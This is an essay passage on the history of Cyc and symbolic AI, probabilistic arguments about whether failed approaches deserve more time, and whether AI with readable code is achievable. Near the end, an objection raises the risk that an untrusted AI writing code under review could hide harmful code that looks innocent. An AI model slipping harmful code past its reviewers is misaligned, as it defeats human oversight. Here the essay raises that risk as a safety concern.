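Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, generalised from this work in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They proposed that a program needs a great deal of knowledge to do a complex task well, and that its abilities change qualitatively once its knowledge crosses a certain threshold. In a later version of the paper, they estimated that the full Cyc would contain about a million concepts. One supporting estimate came from Marvin Minsky, who assumed that a person learns four concepts an hour for 200,000 waking hours before the age of 21, although 21 years contain only about 184,000 hours, including sleep.

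Lenat compared the threshold to priming a pump. People would enter knowledge by hand until Cyc knew enough to learn by reading, and eventually it would do its own experiments. The computer scientist Yuxi Liu collected Lenat's forecasts from four decades of papers, talks and interviews for a 2025 essay. The table compares some of the forecasts with what happened.

| Year | What Lenat expected | What happened |
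|---|---|---|
| 1985 | A desk encyclopedia encoded in about a decade | The team switched to the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out |
| 1989 | Growth from 500,000 entries to about 50 million by the end of 1994, when Cyc would learn mostly by itself | About 1 million hand-entered rules in 1995 |
| 1995 | High hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years | In 2006, a program translating English into Cyc's notation got about half its sentences right |
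| 2001 | 100 million assertions (facts and rules) by 2007, and everything humanity knows by 2011 | About 25 million assertions in 2021 |

The counts aren't strictly comparable, because the team changed its notation around 1990 and re-entered much of the material. But the second row is off by a factor of about fifty.

In *Cyc*, Liu estimates that the project took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce about 30 million assertions. Cycorp, the company Lenat formed to continue the work, published little, so Liu assembled these figures from scattered public statements. Each new assertion cost about a seventh as much after 2015 as before 2010. Lenat's supporters could take this as a sign that Cyc finally had enough knowledge to make further learning easier. Liu thinks the drop may only mean that business rules already written down are easier to enter than common sense.

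Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, had objected to the plan in 1991, in a reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum called *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*. He complained that they jumped from broad claims few people would dispute, such as that intelligence needs knowledge, to the details of a particular program. He thought they had skipped the questions in between, including whether knowledge consists of separate statements and whether a statement means the same thing in every context. "The shop is open", for example, may be true at noon and false at midnight.

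Lenat's contexts can handle the shop, since one of them can record the time. Smith doubted that adding entries would be enough in general, because people also work out what things mean by taking part in a situation. Language models have since learned a great deal from text alone, which counts against the view that taking part is essential. Smith's complaint about the missing argument has held up better. "Intelligence needs knowledge" doesn't imply that a team can type the knowledge in, and Lenat and Feigenbaum gave little reason to believe that a team could, beyond the failure of the alternatives they had tried.

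### The defence of Cyc

Lenat wrote in 1995 that he had begun entering rules by hand with little chance of success and could see no alternative. He argued that a program needs common sense to understand language, and needs to understand language before it can pick up common sense by reading. One of his examples was almost the same as Bar-Hillel's toy box in the pen. Lenat believed that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such cases, so somebody had to enter the first million rules by hand. He said that whether applications really needed Cyc would be "settled empirically", and guessed that most would end up combining it with other tools, including neural networks.

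Cyc found paying customers. Lenat said Cycorp had always been profitable and never gone into debt. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, the CIA asked for Cycorp's help in preventing terrorism, Goldman Sachs in detecting insider trading and the Cleveland Clinic in streamlining databases. Ramanathan Guha, a Google engineer who worked on Cyc in its early years, told the magazine that techniques rooted in the project, such as ways of representing context, have touched most people's lives.

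The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to find patients for medical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives a typical request, "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", a type of heart operation. Cyc was supposed to return the right patients and explain why it had selected them. Lenat later said that the project needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the total, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used in its answers were already there. If he was right, this is the best evidence that general knowledge entered for no particular purpose can be useful in a new field. However, the figures came from the seller, and users chose among Cyc's suggested readings of a request, so it didn't have to understand free English by itself.

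Liu found that Cyc's known commercial uses were database and expert-system work of the kind that firms like Oracle and IBM also sell, and saw no sign that common sense gave Cycorp an advantage. Liu calls part of the essay a hostile assessment, but people who wanted Cyc to succeed had similar complaints. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who both favour symbolic methods, wrote in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do. If Cycorp could have shown that its program had general common sense, it would have had a strong commercial reason to do so.

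In a 2023 paper, published the year Lenat died, he and Marcus explained that people still checked each assertion by hand before it entered Cyc, and that reading English remained an obstacle. They thought that chatbots such as ChatGPT often read English better, and hoped to use them to translate it into Cyc's notation. Under the original plan, Cyc's knowledge was supposed to make language understanding possible.

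### Where symbolic methods work

Symbolic methods have worked very well on problems that people can state exactly. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed Shannon's 1950 plan and searched about 200 million positions a second. Today's strongest chess programs still search in much the same way, although since 2020 the leading one has used a small neural network to score positions.

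Constraint solvers look for a way to satisfy a list of conditions, or prove that there is none. Engineers use them to check chip designs and plan timetables. A solver tries a value for one unknown, follows the consequences until something contradicts a condition, and records the cause so that it never repeats the mistake. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one on the old puzzle of whether you can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with $a^2+b^2=c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5, have the same colour. The solver showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are $2^{7825}$, or about $10^{2355}$, ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, but the solver needed only two days on 800 processors. Following consequences and learning from contradictions let it avoid the kind of combinatorial explosion Lighthill described.

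Proof checkers such as Lean are also symbolic programs, so the neural networks that produced the mathematical results of 2026 get much of their credibility from older, symbolic AI.

Databases of facts are the closest successful relatives of Cyc. Google's knowledge graph and Wikidata, a free database that volunteers maintain, store hundreds of millions of statements such as "Manitoba is a province of Canada". *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) points out that such databases record relationships among particular people, places and organisations, and leave out everyday common sense. Volunteers can look up the capital of Canada, but they have no published list of common-sense facts, such as that you can't see through someone's chest.

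### The claim that failed

The claim that failed is that people could enter enough rules by hand to give a program general common sense, after which it would learn the rest by reading. Lenat's team spent 2,000 person-years on it and missed each of the dates in the table. No failed project could refute the sufficiency half of Newell and Simon's hypothesis, and this one doesn't refute the idea that an intelligent program needs to know a lot. Stephen Wolfram, who built a large collection of computable knowledge himself, says in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that he wholeheartedly agreed with Lenat about that, and that the question was how to encode and use the knowledge.

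Lenat's argument that the first rules had to be entered by hand also failed. In 1995 he imagined a word processor that would use Cyc to notice that "sock" should be "dock" in a sentence about Huck resting his toes on a wooden sock. Language models now catch errors like this, and they learned to do so from text, without hand-entered rules. Chaudhri and colleagues, most of whom work on symbolic methods, acknowledge that neural networks account for much of the progress on the tasks Lenat had in mind for Cyc. They add that programs now do well on tests of what "they" or "it" refers to without the explicit common sense that the tests were meant to detect.

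The necessity claim is harder to judge, because a language model runs on a digital computer and reads and writes symbols. If that makes it a physical symbol system, it fits the hypothesis, but so would almost any program. If a physical symbol system has to reason with explicit statements, as the programs of 1976 did, language models are strong evidence against necessity, at least for the many abilities they have.

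Chaudhri and colleagues still want a successor to Cyc. Their paper came out of a 2025 workshop of more than 50 researchers, some of whom had worked on Cyc. They argue that language models' knowledge is mostly implicit, so nobody can inspect it or guarantee how a model will use it. They want knowledge that people can check, for uses such as planning a robot's actions, spotting false statements and calculating income tax. They think Cyc's restrictive licensing kept other researchers from building on it, and that OpenCyc, the free version, contained too little of Cyc to be widely useful. The new resource would be open to everyone under a non-profit foundation. Programmers could install each of its modules with one command. Language models would draft much of the content, and people would correct it.

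This plan is in some ways more modest than Lenat's. It starts from particular tasks and includes no prediction that the resource will begin to learn by itself once it is large enough. It is also less definite, with no budget, date or target size, and no equivalent of the 1985 promise to rethink the project if it missed its first milestone.

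## The reply that symbolic AI only needs more time

People who favour hand-written rules can answer that Lenat's missed dates don't prove his method wrong, because giving a program common sense may just be a bigger job than he thought. The first satellite flew 54 years after Tsiolkovsky published his equation, and engineers took 45 years to get close to Shannon's limit, so forty years of Cyc may not have been a long enough trial. Some defenders go further and argue that rules will slowly lead to real intelligence, while neural networks quickly yield impressive products but stop short of it. On that view, the past decade is exactly what we should expect. But it is hard to see what would count against a theory if neither the failure of Cyc nor the success of neural networks does.

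The ordinary version of the reply needs four things to be true:

1. Some set of rules would give a program general common sense.
2. People can find those rules and write them down.
3. The work accumulates, so each effort starts nearer the goal than the last one did.
4. Somebody can afford the work that remains.

An argument from possibility in principle supports only the claim that suitable rules exist, which few people dispute. Past failures are evidence about the other three claims, and probability theory can help us work out how much those failures should lower our confidence. The three models below are illustrations that start from guessed numbers, and they are useful for showing how the answers change with those guesses.

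### Forty failures in a row

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, treated each year of research as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of producing AGI by any method. Suppose we put the chance of success in the first year at 1 in $N$. After $n$ years of failure, the chance for the next year is

$$\frac{1}{N+n}$$

The formula works as if we had already seen $N$ trials, one of them successful, and each real failure adds another unsuccessful trial. Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow is the case $N=2$. For AGI, it would have given a 91% chance of success within the first ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious research project, so Davidson started from much lower odds.

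We can apply the same formula to symbolic AI. An optimist who starts with a 1 in 10 chance of success in the first year lowers it to 1 in 50 after forty years of failure, while a more cautious person who starts at 1 in 100 lowers it only to 1 in 140. The optimist's estimate of the chance of success within the next forty years falls from 82% at the start to 45% after those failures, and the cautious person's falls from 29% to 22%. Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years fits the optimist's starting odds, which give a 69% chance of success in that time.

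Failure should therefore lower the confidence of people who expected quick success much more than that of people who always thought the job would take a century or two. A critic who puts the chance of success next year at 1 in 10,000 can't have got that number from forty failures, and must have thought the project nearly hopeless before it began. Davidson drew a similar conclusion about AGI. In his framework, anyone who put the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% had to be relying mainly on a prior expectation that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. He also listed eleven ambitious scientific and technical achievements, and the median time to complete them was 75 years.

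The model considers only whether AGI exists and ignores how close anyone has come, an obvious weakness that Davidson acknowledged. Language models have learned to prove famous theorems since 2021, but under the formula, each of those years would count as another failure. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the framework, objected that it makes no sense to talk about a clear-cut first trial, let alone give it a probability.

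### Seven empty drawers

In Davidson's model, trials are like coin tosses, so a failure is only evidence that the chance of success on each trial is low. In a search, each failure also leaves fewer places to look.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students to imagine looking for a letter in a desk with eight drawers. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in the desk, and all the drawers are equally likely to hold it, so each has a 10% chance. If the first seven drawers are empty, what is the chance that the letter is in the desk, and what is the chance that it is in the eighth drawer?

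An easy way to solve this is to imagine ten drawers, two of them locked, with the letter equally likely to be in any of them. After seven empty drawers, three remain, and only one of those is unlocked. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 8 in 10 to 1 in 3, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 1 in 10 to 1 in 3. Halfway through the search, after four empty drawers, the chances are 2 in 3 and 1 in 6.

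None of the 61 students who first tried problems of this kind got the numbers right. Many left one of the two probabilities unchanged. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others subtracted ten percentage points for every empty drawer. When Falk and colleagues drew the locked drawers for a new group, a third of them got it right, but none of those students could then solve the same problem when it was about waiting for a bus.

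The writer Gwern Branwen, who put the chapter online, compares the desk in *Hope function* with checking every year whether anyone has created AI. He thinks the comparison answers a common way of mocking old forecasts. Suppose that in 1956 someone was 80% sure that AI would arrive within eighty years and thought each decade equally likely. After seven decades without AI, that person should be much less sure that it will arrive by 2036, but more hopeful about the next decade than they were at the start of any earlier one.

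Both sides of the argument about symbolic AI tend to make the students' mistakes. A defender who says that nothing has changed because suitable rules are still possible is keeping the 80% as it was. A critic who says that each failure must make the next attempt less promising forgets that a failure may have ruled something out.

But the hope for the next drawer rises only because the searcher knows how many drawers there are, searches each one properly and remembers which are empty. Falk and colleagues also considered an absent-minded professor who forgets and picks a drawer at random each time. Both kinds of hope fall with each of her failures. After seven, the chance that the letter is in the desk is still 61%, but the chance that her next try will find it has fallen from 10% to 7.6%.

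Nobody has a list of the possible approaches to symbolic AI, but some projects did exhaust the approach they tried. Logic Theorist and its successors showed that general reasoning without much knowledge doesn't go far, and expert systems showed that narrow knowledge doesn't transfer to other subjects. Spending another decade entering common sense by hand, with the same method and a better editor, is closer to repeating an exhausted approach than to trying a new one.

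Another example in the paper is Sherlock Holmes, who was certain that a pearl was inside one of six plaster busts. His certainty never fell as he smashed them, and his hope of finding the pearl in the next one rose to 100%. That is the right way to reason for someone who really is certain. A defender of symbolic AI can be equally certain that suitable rules exist, but the existence proof doesn't show that they are among the rules people will find by looking.

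### When nobody knows the size of the job

Drawers all take about the same time to search, whereas research problems can differ enormously in size. In Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers problems whose difficulty we can't estimate even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or a superintelligence. He suggests spreading our uncertainty evenly on a logarithmic scale, which makes every doubling of the total effort equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If the job needs at least $x$ units of effort and at most $y$, the chance of success by the time we have spent $z$ is

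$$\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance that writing rules by hand can work at all, and that if it can, it needs somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000 person-years. Cyc has used about 2,000, by Liu's estimate. If the method works, the chance that it would have succeeded by then is $\ln 20/\ln 10{,}000$, or 33%, so the chance that it would have failed anyway is 67%. If the method doesn't work, failure was certain. The chance that it works is now

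$$\frac{0.5\times0.67}{0.5\times0.67+0.5}\approx 40\%$$

So 2,000 person-years of failure lower the probability only from 50% to 40%. But the chance that the next 2,000 person-years will succeed is about 4.5%, so this helps the defender less than it seems to. Most of the remaining probability of success depends on efforts far larger than anyone has made.

The same calculation gives different answers if we change the largest effort that the job might need:

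| Largest effort considered | Chance that the method works, after 2,000 person-years | Chance that the next 2,000 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 person-years | 26% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 person-years | 40% | 4.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 person-years | 45% | 2.4% |

A defender can therefore explain the method's failures by saying that the job is much bigger than people thought, but then the next investment is less likely to succeed. Granting the whole argument from possibility doesn't change this much. Even if we had been certain from the start that writing rules by hand would work with a million person-years or less, the chance of success within the next 2,000 would still be only 11%.

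A 4.5% chance of success might be worth paying for. Another 2,000 person-years at Cyc's average cost would come to about $200 million, so the expected return would exceed the cost if success were worth more than about $4.4 billion. General common sense in a machine would surely have been worth that in 1984. The bet is worse now, because language models already do many of the things Lenat wanted common sense for, and a successful Cyc would be worth only what it added to them.

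The even spread on a log scale is a crude assumption. Cotton-Barratt notes that it fails when a solution clearly isn't close. For example, spending an extra $100 on fusion has almost no chance of solving it today. He also assumes that the problem is solvable. When a reader asked what to do if it might not be, he suggested multiplying by the probability that it is.

### Years, labour or ideas

Cyc has run for about forty years and used 2,000 person-years, but it has tried perhaps one main idea, so we could count it as forty trials, 2,000 trials or one. The choice of unit doesn't affect the forecast if we adjust the starting probability to match. Laplace's rule starts at one half whatever the unit, so its estimate of the chance of AGI in the first ten years changes with the unit, from 83% with two-year trials to 91% with yearly trials and 99% with monthly trials.

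The choice of unit also matters when effort speeds up or slows down. For yearly trials, Davidson's central assumption was a 1 in 300 chance of AGI in 1956. After 64 failures the chance was 1 in 364, and the sixteen years to 2036 added up to a 4% chance. The result was 8% when he defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in all the research labour so far, and 15% when he used the computing power behind the largest AI systems. Yearly trials accumulate at the same rate however much work is done. But if total labour grows by 20% in a year, that year contains about 18 steps of 1% each, and computing power was growing faster still.

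The same reasoning partly supports the defender of symbolic AI. Hand-built common sense received little funding after the 1980s, and a year in which hardly anybody worked on a problem is poor evidence that the problem is hard. Counting every year since 1956 as a failure of symbolic AI therefore includes some years of neglect. If coding agents can write and test rules cheaply, the total work done on symbolic AI could grow more in one year than it did in the previous forty.

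Counting labour makes sense if progress depends mostly on the quantity of work, as Lenat believed. If symbolic AI is missing an idea, a thousand people entering facts may try very few different approaches, and a thousand programs doing the same thing may not add many. The defender would then be asking for time to find a new idea, which is much harder to estimate.

### Neural networks before 2012

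Neural networks, the method that won, are the best precedent for the claim that symbolic AI only needs more time. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected Rosenblatt's perceptron to be the start of a machine that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Enthusiasm fell after *Perceptrons* and returned in 1986, but by about 2000 many researchers had moved on to other learning methods that were easier to analyse and often worked better. A critic in 2011 could have pointed to more than fifty years of promises. Under the forty-failures model, the optimist's probability of 1 in 10 would have fallen to about 1 in 63.

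In 2012, after years of disappointing results from neural networks, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered one in the ImageNet competition for labelling photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. So we can't tell from the number of years an approach has disappointed whether it is a dead end or will succeed later.

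*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) explains why it can be sensible to return to an abandoned approach. In Wu's model, someone comes up with approaches that may be sound or flawed and decides how much effort to give each one. If the difficulty of the problem is known, the best strategy never returns to an abandoned approach. If it isn't known, a failure may mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard, and the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones.

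Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A decade of work on a sound approach succeeds 90% of the time if the problem is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard. If the first approach fails for a decade, the chance that it is sound falls to 33%. If two other approaches also fail for a decade each, that suggests the problem is hard. The first approach's failure is then weaker evidence against it, and the chance that it is sound rises to 41%. By this reasoning, the failures of symbolic AI in the 1970s and 1980s were a reason to reconsider neural networks.

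But if the second approach succeeds, the problem was probably easy, so its difficulty is less likely to explain why the first approach failed. The chance that the first approach is sound falls from 33% to 15%. Wu's model stops at the first success, so it doesn't cover this case, but the arithmetic is the same. The success of neural networks may therefore be stronger evidence against hand-written rules than the missed dates were. The argument is weaker if the two methods face different difficulties, and neural networks needed an enormous amount of computing power before they worked.

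### What people could have seen at the time

It is easy to see now which method deserved more time, but it wasn't in 1995. That March, two experts at Bell Labs, Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik, made two bets, each for a fancy dinner. Jackel lost his bet that by 2000 people would understand quantitatively why large neural networks worked well. Vapnik, who helped invent one of the rival methods, lost his bet that by 2005 nobody in his right mind would use networks essentially like those of 1995.

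Still, three differences between neural networks and Cyc were visible before 2012. One was that neural networks had a specific, known bottleneck. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter worked out why networks with many layers were so hard to train. The correction to each weight passes back through the layers from the output, and at every layer the training program multiplies it by the slope of that layer's simple function. The function most people used had a slope of at most one quarter, so after ten layers the correction could shrink to $(1/4)^{10}$, about a millionth of its size, unless large weights made up for it. Once researchers knew this, they could look for functions without the problem. The 2012 network used a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, which has a slope of exactly 1 wherever it is active.

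Results also improved with computing power, on tests that anybody could run. In 1998, neural networks with no special design for images misread about 2.5% of the digits in a standard handwriting collection. In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues used a graphics chip to train a much bigger network of the same kind, with essentially the 1986 method and many distorted copies of the digits. It misread 0.35%. Cyc had no comparable test, only counts of its concepts and assertions, which measured the work put into the program rather than what it could do.

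Neural-network researchers made predictions that came true. Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote in 2012 that their results would improve if they simply waited for faster chips and larger image datasets, which is a clear example of a "more time" reply. By 2015 the winning network's error rate in the same competition, ImageNet, was 3.6%, though better designs contributed to the improvement as well as faster chips.

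In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a general way to make this sort of comparison. He thought we should judge research programmes, which are series of theories with a common core that their supporters refuse to give up. When a prediction fails, the supporters change the assumptions around the core. Lakatos called a programme progressive if these changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if they only fit the programme to what has already happened. When astronomers found Uranus off course, they kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Le Verrier also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it.

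Cyc had a progressive period by this standard. Lenat and colleagues had predicted that entering knowledge would get easier as the program grew, and *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat 1989) reported that each new fact was taking less and less work. After the number of entries fell far short of his forecast, Lenat's 1995 article called the exact number of assertions a red herring. He had a fair reason, since one rule stating that most professions are unrelated can replace a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons". But he didn't replace the count with a test of what Cyc could do, so outsiders had even less evidence for judging its progress than before.

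Lakatos didn't think that researchers must abandon a degenerating programme, because such programmes sometimes recover. His friend Paul Feyerabend replied that this leaves the standard with no force, and asked why, if it is reasonable to wait for a recovery, it isn't reasonable to wait a little longer. Lakatos answered that people may stick with a losing programme as long as they admit it is losing, but that journals may refuse their papers and foundations may refuse them money. By this reasoning, the "more time" reply can justify a researcher's decision to continue working on symbolic AI, but it doesn't justify a demand that others fund the work.

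### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded more broadly from seventy years of AI that general methods that exploit computing power win in the end, and by a large margin. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (Breunig, 2025) quotes the four observations behind this conclusion. Researchers often build their own knowledge into programs. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying. Later it stops helping and even holds them back. Eventually a breakthrough comes from an opposing method that relies on large-scale search and learning.

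Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. His lesson favours methods that improve when computers get faster. It doesn't simply favour neural networks over rules, since the chess programs that beat Kasparov and his successors were symbolic. Using statistics doesn't distinguish the successful methods either, because many statistical methods don't scale, as Beren (2023) points out in *Why GOFAI failed* ("GOFAI" is "good old-fashioned AI", a nickname for symbolic AI).

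Entering common sense by hand is about the worst case for a method that needs more time. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows about a million times in forty years, but a person who could encode one encyclopedia paragraph a day in 1985 can't encode a million a day in 2025. Faster computers helped Cyc reason with its rules but did little to speed up writing them. The falling price of computing made neural networks cheaper to train, but Cyc's main cost was salaries.

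Critics dispute how much the history proves. Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that people had put a lot of ingenuity into the winning systems, for example by designing vision networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, and that the cost of computing matters too. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a hard reading of the lesson, that scale is all you need, from a soft reading, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. She asks whose knowledge a language model's data contains. Language models get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote, so they use far more human knowledge than Cyc did, but nobody had to rewrite it as rules.

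Brooks and Rogers have a good case against the hard reading, but neither point helps Cyc much, because designing a network takes a few people once and the text already existed. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, thinks Sutton's lesson has turned out truer than Sutton could have imagined for search and learning from very large amounts of data, and asks where its limits are. One limit may be reliability. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* describes how scaling raises average performance without eliminating surprising mistakes, so a legal assistant might review 95% of contracts brilliantly and then be confidently wrong about a routine clause. A supporter of explicit rules could reasonably try to prevent such mistakes, because people can inspect and correct rules. That goal is narrower than general common sense, and a better one to seek funding for.

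The four well-chosen past cases in "The Bitter Lesson" make it likely that the next attempt to hand-code expertise will lose to a method that learns, but they don't prove that it will.

### What to ask for along with more time

Anyone who asks for more time should name the bottleneck, a milestone and a date. Unless they name the bottleneck, we can't tell what the time is for. In their 1985 plan for Cyc, Lenat and colleagues said what they would do if connecting it to other programs didn't improve those programs. One possibility, they wrote, was that "we may not have passed the 'knee of the curve' yet". That may have been true, but they gave no way to find out where the knee was, and someone could say the same after any number of failures.

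The milestone has to be an ability that other people can check, and reaching it has to bring the goal nearer. Chess was a poor choice. In a review of old AI forecasts, Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes an account of young researchers in the 1950s and 1960s who believed that getting to the essence of great chess playing would mean reaching the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue reached the milestone in 1997 but couldn't do anything else. ImageNet was a better choice because networks trained to label its photographs turned out to be useful starting points for many other vision tasks.

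Setting a deadline for results answers Feyerabend's question about why we shouldn't wait a little longer. Missing the deadline needn't end the project, but its supporters should then explain what went wrong and what they will change.

Lenat's 1989 article meets all three conditions, which most of his critics and rivals did not. He identified the bottleneck as the shortage of common-sense knowledge and the milestone as the crossover, when it would become cheaper for Cyc to learn by itself than for people to keep entering knowledge by hand. He had scheduled the crossover for ten years after the project started, so his joking answer to the title's question, "When will machines learn?", was "September 1, 1994". He also expected other researchers to count him as a learning researcher again in the late 1990s.

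The date passed without a crossover. In his 1995 article, Lenat wrote that Cyc was "moving toward the transition point". This claim was weaker than his missed prediction, since he didn't explain why the crossover was late or how anyone would recognise it.

A new proposal for hand-written common sense would first have to explain what went wrong. Saying that the project needed more people isn't enough, because the 1985 plan already listed hiring more people as a remedy if the encyclopedia fell behind schedule, and the project has since used thirteen times the 150 person-years that Lenat and colleagues allowed for encoding it. If the bottleneck was labour, the proposal needs a source of labour far cheaper than people, and an early test of whether the resulting rules work outside the examples their writers had in mind.

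## Whether rule-based AI with readable code is now within reach

In 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter about the prospect of aligning a system made of 175 billion inscrutable numbers. GPT-3 has that many weights. A person reading one per second, day and night, would need about 5,500 years to read them all and would learn very little, because a single weight rarely corresponds to a fact that anyone could check. Some people who worry about AI conclude that developers should instead have built systems with code that people can read.

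In August 2025 Steven Byrnes asked what an alternative to inscrutable AI would look like, and whether its source code would contain facts such as "tires are usually black". If so, the code would be too long for anyone to follow. If not, the code must define an algorithm that learns such facts by itself. That algorithm could be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 among the inscrutable systems.

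Byrnes couldn't think of an alternative that avoided the choice between a system too large to read and one too small to hold what a person knows. Turning the 175 billion numbers into arrows in a diagram of causes and effects, with no names on the boxes, wouldn't make them readable. A system with only 175,000 numbers might be readable, but the average adult knows about 20,000 words. That leaves fewer than nine numbers for each word and everything the person knows about what it names.

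### Does the opacity come from the networks or from the world?

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) had already argued, in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, that neural networks are hard to understand because the world they model is complicated. A network that recognises pictures develops detectors for shapes and faces because pictures contain them. Text can describe anything that exists or could exist, so 1a3orn expected any model that predicts text as well as a transformer to be hard to understand at first, whatever its design. 1a3orn added that animals became intelligent by growing larger networks of neurons, and that within a few years networks a student could put together outperformed hand-built programs for vision and translation. This is good evidence about which methods people can get to work but, as 1a3orn accepted, weaker evidence that no other method exists.

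A theorem proved in 2006 by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, supports the same side. It shows that a program able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself, where a sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, someone can write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite digit each time. The predictor is wrong about every digit of that output, although the second program is only a few lines longer. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, cites this result in suggesting that people could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would come to look like noise as it learned.

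Ordinary text isn't constructed to defeat a particular predictor, as Legg's sequences are, so the theorem doesn't set a minimum size for a good language model. A long program can also still be readable. Anyone can look up tyres in an encyclopedia and correct the entry, and Cyc's rules could be looked up and corrected in the same way. For Byrnes's argument to work, the entries in a long program would also have to interact so much that nobody could tell what the whole system would do.

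Some of the people who replied to Byrnes had hoped for something in between, a system that learns its own facts but stores them in a form that people understand. Simple systems like this exist, such as one kind of spam filter that counts words. If "free" appears in 20% of spam messages and 2% of others, the filter multiplies the odds that a message is spam by ten whenever it finds that word. It could learn a million such numbers, and a person could still say what each one means. But the filter ignores word order, and nobody has found a method that is this easy to understand and also writes as well as a language model.

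Much early work on AI safety assumed that a system's goals would be separate from its knowledge, so people could check the goals even if the knowledge was enormous. In a language model, the same weights hold both goals and knowledge. Wyeth doubts that elegant code would be safe anyway, because safety depends on what the program is trying to achieve. One reader of Wyeth's post commented that understanding an AI well often only lets people predict how it will kill them.

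Another reply to Byrnes borrowed a rule from security engineering, which is to restrict how people build a thing instead of trying to secure it afterwards. A loop might take a number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 1. Computers have checked every starting number up to $2^{71}$, but as of August 2025 nobody had proved that the loop always stops. A programmer who makes it give up after a million steps knows that it will stop. The coding rules of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory require such a limit on almost every loop.

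The rule makes a program easier to check, but it doesn't show that a program written under such restrictions could do what GPT-3 does.

### A proposal for plainly coded AI

Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French Centre for AI Safety, suggested in 2024 that language models could write a rule-based AI with readable code. A powerful model would write ordinary code inside a laboratory. When the program made a mistake, the model would propose an edit, which people and other programs would review and test before accepting. Only the reviewed code would leave the laboratory.

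The best precedent offered for readable rule-based AI is the chess program Stockfish. Before it added a neural network in 2020, its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 while its code stayed at around 14,000 lines. With that rating gap, the later version should win about 99% of the points against the earlier one. So people and automatic tests can greatly improve a readable program without making it longer. This may not carry over to other tasks, because chess has exact rules and Stockfish gets much of its strength from search.

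Gédéon and Segerie imagined a person who learns one concept a minute for 20 years to show that general intelligence might fit in plain code. That makes about 10 million concepts, or 100 million lines of code at ten lines each, which is about the size of Apple's macOS. The learning rate is 15 times what Minsky assumed for Cyc, so the estimate is generous in that respect. But ten lines per concept is a guess, and the muddy tyre example suggests that some concepts need many more. The calculation also leaves out how anyone would find the right lines.

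Researchers built a small prototype to recognise one category of flower, mostly daisies. One tiny network looked for petals, another looked for the disc in the middle, and a third combined them into a flower head. The full system classified 76% of pictures correctly in a test where guessing would give 50%. An ordinary network of similar size got 92%. The prototype also relied on a large neural network to cut the pictures into pieces, and the researchers sorted the pieces by hand because the AI models they tried were too unreliable. The arrangement of the parts was readable, but recognising the parts still depended on neural networks.

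Readers raised several objections. One cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write harmful code that looks innocent, as a warning to anyone who plans to review code by an intelligent and untrusted author. Another wanted to see the method work on text. In a related discussion, a former robotics programmer challenged people to write a function that counts the palm trees in a photograph, given as a grid of numbers. The programmer conceded that an army of superintelligent coders might build a chatbot by hand, but expected it to fail when given an unfamiliar situation.

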